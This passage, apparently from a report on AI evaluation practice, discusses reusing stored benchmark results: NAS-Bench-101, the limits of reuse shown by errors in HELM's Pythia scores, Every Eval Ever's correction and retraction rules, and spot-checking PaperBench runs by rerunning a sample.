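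NAS-Bench-101, an older example, shows how much computation reuse can save when researchers know in advance what they will need. It is a stored table of results for many neural-network designs, and building it took more than 100 years of processor time on Google's AI chips. Researchers who develop methods for finding good designs can now look up each result instead of using between one and more than 100 GPU-hours on every run. This works only for designs in the table.

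### What reuse cannot supply

Stored outputs can't show how a new model would perform, or how the old one would do with a new prompt, a different scaffold or a larger token budget. These limits matter most for safety evaluations of new models, since no stored outputs exist when testing begins.

Reuse doesn't provide independent evidence either. Ten papers that analyse the same run all share its mistakes and random error. For example, anyone who reuses HELM's official Pythia scores on SyntheticReasoning-Natural gets the zeros caused by the line-break problem. An item response model fitted to those scores would also overestimate the questions' difficulty, especially if the data covered few other language models.

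Every Eval Ever doesn't overwrite accepted records. Under its proposed rules, maintainers would add a corrected record and link the old one to it, or mark a faulty record as retracted and give the reason. This keeps earlier analyses reproducible, but people who downloaded the old score may miss the correction unless they check for updates.

Before relying on someone else's run, an evaluator can rerun a small random sample of it. Rerunning two of PaperBench's 20 papers would cost about $950. This might reveal a broken environment or a missing tool, but two papers are too few to confirm the overall score.
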